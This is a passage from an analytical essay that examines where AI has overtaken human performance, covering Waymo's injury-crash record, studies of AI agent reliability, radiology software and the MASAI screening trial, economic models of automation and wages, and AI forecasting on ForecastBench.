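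Those reductions are at junctions, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404, and in crashes involving no other vehicle, where it had 2 against 72. It also had far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians (7 against 93) and cyclists (9 against 65). Rear-end collisions were only 48% below the expected number (88 against 169) and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In the supervised miles up to 2020, a Waymo car was the rear vehicle in only one such collision, which was simulated. If that pattern has held, most of these crashes are other drivers' mistakes and form an error floor that Waymo can lower only slightly while people drive the other cars.

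Such a floor might explain why Waymo's lead has hardly grown. The first peer-reviewed comparison, published in 2024 and covering 7.1 million miles, found that Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and the figure is now 82%. The lead in serious injuries has risen from 85% to 95% since the study of the first 56.7 million miles, but there are so few cases that the change could be due to chance. These cumulative figures mix old software with new and easy districts with hard ones, so they could hide some improvement. Still, they show no sign that injury crashes have kept falling tenfold every few years.

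### Which human level Waymo has passed

Waymo's cars have a lower injury rate per mile than the average human driver on ordinary streets in five American cities. They can request information from a remote worker in unclear situations, so the record reflects a machine with occasional human help. None of the five cities gets much snow, and the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The comparison excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. In August 2026 Waymo had not yet begun driverless tests on Dallas freeways, and in July it was still preparing for driverless operation in Denver, where its cars will encounter winter snow.

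Nobody has shown that self-driving cars cause fewer deaths per mile than people do. Waymo's total mileage is within 2% of RAND's 275 million miles, but that distance is enough only if there are no deaths, and Waymo does not publish fatal crashes as a separate category. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to draw a conclusion. At the national rate, people would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, which is too few for a comparison unless Waymo's cars had caused none.

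Whether Waymo has passed a sober and attentive driver is also uncertain, but the evidence favors Waymo. The average driver has 5.6 times as many injury crashes as Waymo, so a sober, attentive driver would have to be 5.6 times safer than average to match it.

 That seems a lot to ask of sobriety and attention alone, but no direct measurement settles it.

Waymo uses a model of an attentive driver to judge individual crashes. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child who stepped out from behind a tall SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before contact, and the child had minor injuries. According to Thubron, Waymo said a fully attentive person in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This comparison covers only reactions after the child became visible, so it doesn't show whether a careful person would already have been driving more slowly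 outside a school at drop-off time.

Waymo's record is also weak evidence about other companies' cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that in San Francisco, Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than human Uber drivers, while Cruise's crashed much more often.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) points out that the safety of Tesla's supervised system depends partly on the person who watches the road and takes over. A low crash rate is therefore evidence about the person and the software together. The paper also notes that companies usually compare their systems with average drivers, and rarely with similar people in similar cars.

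### Consistency in AI agents

Karpathy cited self-driving to explain why he expects AI agents to need a decade of work. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as searching the web or changing a booking. Agents often impress people in demonstrations, as self-driving cars did in the 2010s, but it is unclear how quickly they will become dependable.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another, τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the agent's consistency on that task is

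(2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds all five times or fails all five times. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The measure therefore separates consistency from ability, unlike a crash rate.

The researchers also reworded instructions, introduced technical faults, and checked whether agents could identify their likely failures. They combined the results into an overall reliability score, but reported the severity of rule-breaking separately so that rare disasters would not be obscured by a good average. Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on GAIA.

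Some parts of reliability improved. Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates better, and they broke fewer rules. But they still often failed tasks they had solved on another attempt, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between attempts because they have more ways to approach a task.

The study used only two benchmarks and set up the agent in only one way on each, which is a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general. The consistency score also flattens near its maximum. An agent that improved from 99% to 99.9% success on every task would raise its score only from 0.96 to about 0.996. The models in the study still scored low enough to leave plenty of room for visible gains, so this flattening does not explain their results.

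How much consistency matters depends on whether somebody checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programmers widely use coding assistants despite their mistakes, because a person reviews the output. Without that check, failures add up. An agent with an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each task has only a 12% chance of completing twenty in a row. At 99% the chance is 82%, and at 99.9% it is 98%.

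## Radiology: what a task is worth once software does it well

Self-driving cars took years longer than promised to outperform human drivers. Software for reading medical images matched humans on many tests roughly on schedule, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists and paying them more. Radiology is therefore a good test of the premise that software's value rises with its measured performance.

### Hinton's forecast

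In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the deep learning techniques behind most modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to the podcast site Data Skeptic, he called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists in five years, then added that it might take ten. The Decoder reports that he expected software to win because it can learn from far more images than any doctor will ever see. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Hinton shared the stage with two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, and that nobody objected.

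Gans separates Hinton's prediction about how well software would read images from his advice, which was about how many radiologists hospitals would need. The advice followed from the prediction only if reading images was most of the job and hospitals would let software do it alone. A doctor who began training in the United States in 2016 would have qualified in about 2021, when Hinton expected software to be ahead.

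### Software against radiologists

The prediction held up well on narrow questions. CheXNet, a 2017 model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detects pneumonia more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists and takes less than a second per image. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 700 radiology models, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote, in a post reproduced by Willison (2025), that as far as he could tell, nobody had identified a task at which radiologists still beat AI.

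But radiologists do more than answer questions set in advance. Most models look for one finding in one kind of image, such as broken ribs in a chest scan, and a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a day's work. About 60% of the models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which make up a minority of the images. A radiologist who commented on the Works in Progress article welcomed tools that find lung nodules, but said they came nowhere near making complex, big-picture diagnoses.

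In breast screening, software may be close to the limit of its accuracy. A common measure of accuracy, called AUC, is the probability that a program gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen woman with cancer than to a randomly chosen woman without it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* lists AUCs between 0.921 and 0.928 for four systems on data from Norway's screening programme. Such close agreement between separate systems suggests a limit, perhaps because some cancers do not yet show in the image. That would limit human readers too, so software could still surpass them.

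### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence about software in use comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women attending routine breast screening to one of two procedures. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University, which ran the trial.

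Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, brings together the trial's three published analyses:

| | Radiologists with software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared before the next screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

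Screening found 29% more cancers in the group with software (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The second row, from the final results that Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published in *The Lancet*, covers cancers that appear between screenings, which matter because the readers may have missed them. ecancer, a medical news site, reported a 12% reduction in these cancers, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial supports the more modest claim it was designed to test, that using software would not let appreciably more cancers through.

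Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have harmed the patient. The trial did not measure how many of the extra cancers were of this kind, or whether fewer women died.

Radiologists in the software group did 44% less reading, which follows almost directly from the trial's design. If a share s of the mammograms gets two readings and the rest get one, the average falls from 2 to 1 + s, a reduction of (1 − s)/2. A reduction of 44.2% implies that s was about 12%. Nearly all the reduction came from leaving out the second reader, and a radiologist still looked at every image. MASAI therefore showed that one radiologist with software can do the work of two, at least for most mammograms. It did not test software against radiologists.

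### More radiologists, better paid

The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has increased the radiology staff at its main site in Rochester, Minnesota, by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. American radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and the share of vacant posts was the highest ever. Knowable Magazine reported in 2026 that the profession was still growing.

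Works in Progress puts radiologists' average income in 2025 at $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), writing in Fortune, gives an average of $571,000 for the same year. American consumer prices rose by more than a third over the decade, so by the first figure radiologists' real income grew by only about a tenth. These figures rule out the collapse that Hinton's advice assumed, but they don't show that software raised the demand for radiologists. An ageing population needs more scans anyway, and hospitals might have hired even more people without the software.

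In May 2025, Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expects radiologists and AI to interpret most images together, with AI making the radiologists "a whole lot more efficient". This is a reasonable defence of his prediction, but if he meant only image analysis, he had no grounds for telling hospitals to stop training people for the rest of the job.

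### From reading images to the whole job

Researchers who followed radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors, teaching and doing other work. Suppose that reading takes a share s of the working day and software makes it k times faster. If the other work on each case takes as long as before, a radiologist's output is multiplied by

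1/(1 − s + s/k)

However large k becomes, this can never exceed 1/(1 − s). It is the same limit that Thorstad applies to self-improving AI.

| Share of time spent reading | Reading twice as fast | Reading ten times as fast | Instant reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.20 | 1.43 | 1.50 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

If reading takes a third of the time, even infinitely fast software raises output by at most half. But the study's figure of 36% may be too low for many radiologists. Another commenter on the Works in Progress article pointed out that the study's working day included meals, teaching, and operations that some radiologists perform using live images. A radiologist who doesn't teach or operate may well read for most of the day, and the software could then let them handle several times as many cases.

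The limit on output does not by itself protect anyone's job. If each radiologist handles 1.5 times as many cases and the number of cases stays the same, hospitals need a third fewer radiologists. So far the number of cases has grown, and hospitals have had legal and medical reasons not to leave the reading to software.

### Cheaper reading and more scans

Radiology had already become much faster once, in the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and by 98% for CT scans within a year. The typical wait for an X-ray report on an emergency patient who had gone home fell from 76 hours to 38. Yet the hospitals laid off no radiologists, because doctors ordered more scans. Between 2000 and 2008 the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%. Whole-body CT scans, which doctors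 had reserved for exceptional injuries, became a common choice.

In what economists call the Jevons paradox, making a process more efficient leads people to use it so much more that total use of the input rises. Software could enlarge or shrink the radiology profession, depending on how much the number of scans grows. If software raised each radiologist's output by 50% and the number of scans grew by 60%, hospitals would need 7% more radiologists. If scans grew by only 20%, hospitals would need a fifth fewer.

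The growth after 2000 also had other causes, including faster scanners, so it probably overstates how strongly demand responds to cheaper reading. There must also be a limit to how many scans a patient can use. But demand may keep growing for reasons unrelated to software. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that guidelines now also recommend breast screening for women in their forties and early seventies, which will mean more mammograms to read.

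### Who answers for a mistake

To sell software that assists a doctor, a company only has to show the FDA that the software matches products already on the market. If the software will work alone, the company must also show that it rejects images it cannot handle, such as blurred ones, because no doctor will be there to notice a fault that could harm thousands of patients.

Insurers are cautious for the same reason. Wrong diagnoses account for about a third of malpractice payouts in the United States, and standard contracts now often cover only readings that a licensed doctor has reviewed. One insurer offers a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". A hospital that let software sign its reports might have to pay for the software's mistakes itself.

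These obstacles differ from the ones in earlier cases because a rule requiring a doctor's signature has no score that rises each year. Regulators may change the rule because software has improved, but the change isn't automatic. IDx-DR, which looks for eye damage in people with diabetes, shows that a company can get past both the regulator and the insurers. In a trial with 900 patients, software of this kind found 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. The FDA allows IDx-DR to work without a doctor on adults with no earlier diagnosis and clear photographs. If the software gets such a case wrong, its maker pays for the damage.

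Keeping a doctor involved does not always improve the result. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Written cases are much tidier than real ones, so the trial does not justify removing the doctor, but a law that requires human review may sometimes make decisions worse.

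### Good scores that do not travel

The measure may also not reflect the task. A model's accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on images from hospitals that didn't supply its training data. Scanners and record-keeping differ between hospitals, and training sets leave out the dark, blurred and ambiguous images that radiologists see every day. One radiologist told Works in Progress about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Among the models the FDA cleared in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested on data from only one hospital.

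Breast screening had gone through this once before. In the 1990s, an older kind of software improved radiologists' accuracy in trials. The FDA approved it in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, began paying radiologists an extra $7 per mammogram to use it. By 2010, they used it on about 74% of mammograms. But researchers who examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the seven clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies without detecting more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018. MASAI is better evidence than those early trials because it took place inside an ordinary screening programme, but it covered one country and one product.

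Software may also make doctors less skilled if they lose practice. In a study that Sánchez reviews, doctors found growths that can turn into bowel cancer in 28.4% of examinations before they began using detection software routinely. After they began using it, they found such growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

### When passing people is worth something

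Radiology suggests that a task must meet three conditions before a machine overtaking people at it changes what human work is worth. First, further gains must still matter. Cutting the wait for a report from 76 hours to 38 changed what doctors could do for patients, but cutting the reading itself from a second to a tenth of a second would change nothing if the patient's next appointment is not until Thursday. Second, other steps must not hold back the result, as conversations with patients and legal review do in hospitals. Third, buyers must not care who did the work. They do care in chess, unlike in most paid labour.

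Where a task meets these conditions, machines take over. Works in Progress reports that machines make 94% of the decisions about what to remove from Facebook and 98% on Instagram. The same happened with lifts, where passengers only want to reach the right floor. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) lists lift operators, typists and travel agents among the once-ubiquitous workers whose tasks are now mostly done by software and simple machines.

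Parts of radiology meet the conditions too. At iKang, a Chinese company that sells health check-ups, software now reads images first and a senior radiologist reviews the result. This reduced missed diagnoses and the firm's labour costs, according to a University of Hong Kong case study. According to a 2025 journal article that Wade excerpts, employers, software vendors and private-equity firms will take most of the gains from AI in radiology. So far this has not shown up in American radiologists' pay, but they are in short supply, and the shortage may not last.

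Translation meets the conditions better than radiology does. Someone who wants to understand a foreign manual usually doesn't care who translated it, and few translations need a signature outside courts and official documents. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), the economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared local US labour markets between 2010 and 2023. Translator employment grew more slowly where people took up Google Translate faster, by about 0.7 percentage points for each extra percentage point of use. They estimated that the country would have gained about 28,000 more translator jobs without machine translation.

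These are mostly jobs that never appeared, so the study does not show that the profession shrank. Places with many Google Translate users may also differ in other ways that affect the demand for translators. Still, slower job growth is the opposite of what happened in radiology, and it began years before language models could translate as well as they do now. Automation can also increase the number of people in a job while lowering their pay, as Gans points out in EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, because the job no longer needs scarce expertise. A translator who corrects a machine's drafts may have plenty of work at a lower rate.

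### Why value moves to the slow tasks

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that playing a string quartet takes as many people and minutes as it did when it was written, while a factory worker produces far more goods than before. Musicians' pay must still rise with factory pay, or musicians will leave for other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods. This effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, implies that when machines make some work very cheap, a growing share of spending goes to the work they have not made cheaper.

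The economist Charles Jones (2026) makes a related argument about "weak links" in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive.

Jones and Tonetti write this as a formula. If Y1, Y2 and so on are the amounts of each task that the economy performs, total output is

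Y = (Y1^((σ−1)/σ) + Y2^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

The number σ describes how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. They set it below 1, so that every task is essential. If σ is one half, the formula becomes much simpler:

1/Y = 1/Y1 + 1/Y2 + …

If there are ten tasks and each Yi is 10, output Y is 1. When machines make one task unlimited, its term disappears and output rises only to 1.11. With five unlimited tasks output is 2, and with nine it is 10. Output has no ceiling only when the tenth task also becomes unlimited, so the last crossing adds more than the other nine together.

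The size of the gains depends heavily on σ. In one of Jones's illustrations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and total output rises by only 19%, according to Conversable Economist (2026). The formula gives that result if σ is 0.2, but if σ is 0.5, output doubles. Nobody knows the right value for tasks that machines have never done before, so forecasts of this kind are much less certain than the calculation itself.

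Jones and Tonetti also looked for weak links in American data. They estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. By this estimate, improving machines at a fixed set of tasks added little compared with automating new ones. The estimate calls for caution because they used ChatGPT to judge which tasks businesses had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic".

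In their model, the crossing itself also saves a business nothing, because the business switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same for the same work. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps getting better or cheaper and the worker hardly does.

### O-ring jobs

In 1986 a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although the rest of the shuttle worked. The economist Michael Kremer named a model of production after it, in which the qualities of all the steps multiply, so one bad step can ruin the product. The economist Alex Imas points out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that a drummer who is mostly on the beat does not give a mostly good performance.

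*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. Suppose a radiologist chooses the right scan, reads it and explains the result, each with a quality of 0.8. The quality of the whole is 0.8³, or 0.51. If software reads the scan with a quality of 0.95, the whole rises to 0.61. If the radiologist also uses the freed time to raise the other two tasks to 0.9, the whole rises to 0.77, and most of the gain from 0.51 comes from those two tasks.

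The same example shows that software may not need to overtake the radiologist to benefit a hospital. Software that reads slightly worse than the radiologist, with a quality of 0.75, still raises the whole to 0.61 if the freed time brings the other tasks to 0.9. A hospital with no use for the freed time might gain little even from software that reads much better than the radiologist.

Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise when machines do part of the job, because good work on the remaining tasks becomes more valuable. They conclude that the usual estimate of AI's threat to a job, the share of its tasks AI can do, overstates the danger when those tasks depend on one another. Radiology fits their account well, but their result applies only if automation leaves the worker something to do.

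### If machines take over each limiting task in turn

The best defense of the convergence argument starts from that condition. A weak link protects workers only until a machine can do that task too. If machines keep improving, they will reach the next limiting task, then the one after that. Radiologists may turn from reading scans to advising other doctors, but software may learn to do that as well. On this view, Hinton's critics have shown that overtaking radiologists at one task was not enough to replace them, but have given no reason to think that machines won't overtake them at the others.

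Jones and Tonetti accept much of this. In their simulations, automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, and growth explodes once machines take over the last weak links. They disagree with the optimists about how long this takes. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy becomes like the computer industry, income in the model becomes infinite in about 2060. The blog Bayesian Investor (2026), whose author expects automation to come sooner, forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Steady progress on one task cannot settle the disagreement, because it depends on when machines can do the hardest tasks.

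In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that computers can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. His examples of supplementary work include hospitality, the arts and perhaps academic economics. Under his assumptions, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, possibly alongside people, while some supplementary work is still done entirely by people.

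Wages do not fall to zero in this economy. In fact, workers as a group earn at least as much as before, provided that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. But their wages stop rising while output keeps growing. If H is the computing power needed to reproduce all human work and Q is the computing power of all machines, labour's share of income can be no greater than

H/(Q + H)

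As Q grows, this share approaches zero.

Restrepo's figures suggest this could take a long time. He estimates that the world's computers can perform 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so the computers match 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Q would have to grow 80,000-fold to eight-million-fold to equal the brains of eight billion people. Computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since 2007, and at that pace the growth would take roughly 25 to 40 years. It would take much less time if software needs fewer operations than a brain for the same work, or if companies keep building data centres faster than in the past.

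The result also depends on the assumption that machines can do every task at a finite cost, which applies the premise about ceilings to all work. Restrepo does not try to prove this assumption.

### Comparative advantage and scarce computing power

Some economists reply that people will keep valuable work even if machines are better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still pays the secretary to type, because an hour of her time is worth more in court. Economists call this comparative advantage, and David Ricardo applied it to trade between countries in the nineteenth century. Computing power is scarce, so perhaps it should be used where machines' lead over people is greatest, and people should do the rest.

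Restrepo agrees that scarcity keeps human work worth something, but he shows that the cost of the computing power needed to replace that work limits its price. Suppose that software needs five units of computing power to do what a translator does in an hour, and a unit costs $2. A customer who has no preference between the two will pay the translator at most $10 an hour. If better software needs only one unit, the limit falls to $2.

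In Restrepo's model, machines will also do part of each essential task. If they expanded only their own tasks, the human tasks would hold back the whole economy, and it would soon be worth using some computing power on those too. The machines are like the very large country in Ricardo's theory, which may produce both goods itself when it trades with a very small one, and so set the price at which the goods exchange.

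Comparative advantage can also fail within a single job. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats jobs as sequences of steps. If AI does the steps before and after a given step, having AI do that step too may be cheaper, even if a person would do it better, because each handover takes time.

Radiologists' record pay is equally consistent with a lasting need for them and with a temporary premium. In one version of Restrepo's model, progress in software determines the pace of automation, and workers whose tasks machines cannot yet do earn large premiums for a time. Their wages drop suddenly when machines can do the last of those tasks.

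Critics of Restrepo look for a task that machines will never take over. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) proposes physical work. If even one essential physical task is impossible for machines, however much computing power they have, people keep an essential role. The logic is correct, but such a task has to exist. A task that machines could do with enough computing power preserves that role only if computing power stops growing.

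*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that the lasting limit on growth is instead the cost of having people verify what machines produce, because unverified work may look useful while doing harm. Radiology supports this up to a point, since insurers still insist on a doctor's review. But machines can also learn to check. In Swedish breast screening, a second radiologist read each mammogram to catch what the first had missed, and in the MASAI trial software replaced that second reader for most mammograms.

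## Forecasting contests: a crossing predicted for late 2026

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a public test of AI forecasting, projected from a linear trend that AI would match the best human forecasters in about November 2026. In July 2026 it reported that AI had probably done so already. As with Berliner's chess forecast, researchers published the date in advance and had a human score to compare with. Forecasting also tests the premise about ceilings, because some events are unpredictable and the best people may already be close to the highest accuracy anyone can reach.

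### Superforecasters and the Brier score

Superforecasters are people who have repeatedly predicted world events much more accurately than most. They first attracted attention in the Good Judgment Project, a series of contests that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run. One question was whether Greece would still be in the European Union in June 2012. According to *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), superforecasters had no special knowledge of most of the subjects but still beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data.

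*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's test. Every two weeks, AI systems give probabilities for hundreds of events that have not happened yet, so no model can have memorised the answers. Half of the overall score comes from dataset questions, such as whether protests in Niger will increase by at least 10% in a month, which software writes from regularly updated statistics. The other half comes from market questions, which are taken from forecasting sites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as the crowd's probability.

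The test uses the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability f, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the score is

(f − o)²

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a government will fall by June. If it falls, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If it survives, the score is 0.8², or 0.64. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Even a perfect forecaster cannot average zero unless every event is certain. Let p be the best probability that anyone could work out from the information available. A forecaster who answers f will then score, on average,

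p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Skill can reduce the second part to zero but cannot reduce the first. For events with a true probability of 80%, the best possible average score is 0.16. The lowest possible average for the whole test is the mean of p(1 − p) over all its questions, which nobody knows.

The human level dates from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters together answered 200 questions over nine days. Their median forecast scored 0.096. The median forecast from 500 members of the public scored 0.121, and the best AI model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122.

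Karger and colleagues also estimated how much computing power it would take to train a model that matched the superforecasters. In their data, each doubling of that computing power lowered the Brier score by about 0.008, so exponential growth in computing again produced only linear gains. The trend line reached the superforecasters' score at about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations, but the top of the 95% confidence interval was almost 900 times the bottom.

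### The October 2025 extrapolation

A year later the institute estimated a date. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, adjusted every score for the difficulty of the questions, because newer models had answered different ones. On the adjusted scale superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that pace a gap of 0.020 closes in

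0.020/0.016 = 1.25 years

Counting from GPT-4.5's release in February 2025 gives a crossing date of May 2026, and counting from the October report gives January 2027. The institute's fitted line reaches the human score between those dates, in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028. That projection is closer to the view of the economist Tyler Cowen, who had expected AI to catch up within one or two years, than to that of the forecaster Nate Silver, who had said 10 to 15.

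This linear trend could not last long. A model that reached 0.081 in November 2026 and kept gaining 0.016 a year would reach perfect foresight in about five years. The linear trends for Olympic sprinters also lead to an impossible result, but only after six centuries.

The gap was so small that the shape of the curve had little effect on the predicted date, unless unpredictability set a floor close to the human score. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.131. A straight line from GPT-4 through GPT-4.5 reaches the human score of 0.081 in about June 2026, and a curve that falls by the same percentage each year reaches it about four months later. If the floor is 0.07, and only the part of the score above it shrinks by a constant percentage each year, the date moves to early 2028.

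Much of GPT-4.5's score on market questions also came from other forecasters. ForecastBench gave the models a recent market price with each of these questions, and GPT-4.5 mostly repeated it. Its answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices, and half were within 0.5 percentage points of them. Bastani and colleagues acknowledged that this revealed little about the model's own ability. Without the prices, models were improving on market questions by 0.036 a year, more than twice as fast as on the whole test.

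### The claim of parity

The institute repeated the calculation in January 2026, after opening the test to outside teams, which could let their systems search the web or combine several models. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds put the gap at 0.017 and again projected parity in November 2026.

Superforecasters still led in April. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gives scores on market questions of 80.3 for superforecasters and 75.8 for the best AI system. These figures use the Brier Index, which the institute had introduced in March:

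100 × (1 − √Brier score)

On this scale, a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. The AI system's Brier score on these questions, where lower is better, was still about 50% higher than the superforecasters'.

In July the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

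The institute tested whether Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall and obtained a p-value of 0.41. If they were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The result gives no reason to think that either is better, but it doesn't show that they are equal, because a test with too few questions can give a high p-value even when there is a real difference. The institute also judged systems from xAI and Google DeepMind to be level with superforecasters, though their p-values, between 0.14 and 0.16, are somewhat stronger evidence of a difference.

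The institute acknowledged that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the adjustment connecting them with newer questions becomes less reliable over time. It also acknowledged that many of the confidence intervals overlapped so much that the results suggested parity rather than an AI lead.

If the claim is right, parity came about four months before the projected date and well within the interval. But the October line described models that worked from simple instructions without access to news, while Cassi's system runs searches and combines models. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a digest of analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, estimates that good additions of this kind are worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models, which is more than enough to explain the early arrival.

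Superforecasters had expected a later date. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, their median forecast was that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. They may still be right, because beating the human score is harder than matching it.

### A human score from 2024

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, disputed the July claim within days. It has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. In *Not So Fast*, it points out that AI systems keep improving while the human score on ForecastBench comes from a single exercise in 2024. That score has stayed the same because nobody has measured it again.

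People may have improved since then, partly by using AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results appear to be public yet.

Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although research shows that teams do better. This criticism is only partly fair, because Karger and colleagues report that participants could see and discuss one another's forecasts from about halfway through the nine days. Still, each question received an average of only eight forecasts, while Good Judgment says it normally assigns 16 or more people.

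When the Forecasting Research Institute posted the October report on a forum, a commenter saw a bias in the opposite direction. The institute compares one AI model with the median of a group of people, and a group's median is usually more accurate than any particular member. A model that equals the median has therefore probably overtaken most individual superforecasters. This applies less to Cassi, whose system also combines several forecasts.

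Hundreds of AI entries compete with this one human group, so some may get ahead by luck. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary ranking that covers only dataset questions, but three of them had dropped below by April. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. Luck is less likely to explain so many, but the 17 results are not independent, because the entries answered similar questions and some came from the same company.

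The questions may also differ from those that matter to people who pay for forecasts. One market question was whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. ForecastBench includes only yes-or-no questions, while a government may want to know how a proposed law would change the chance of a recession. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions like this when the institute tested it about a year before the essay appeared. Experts at the institute thought it still trailed top superforecasters on them.

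### Did anyone beat the market price?

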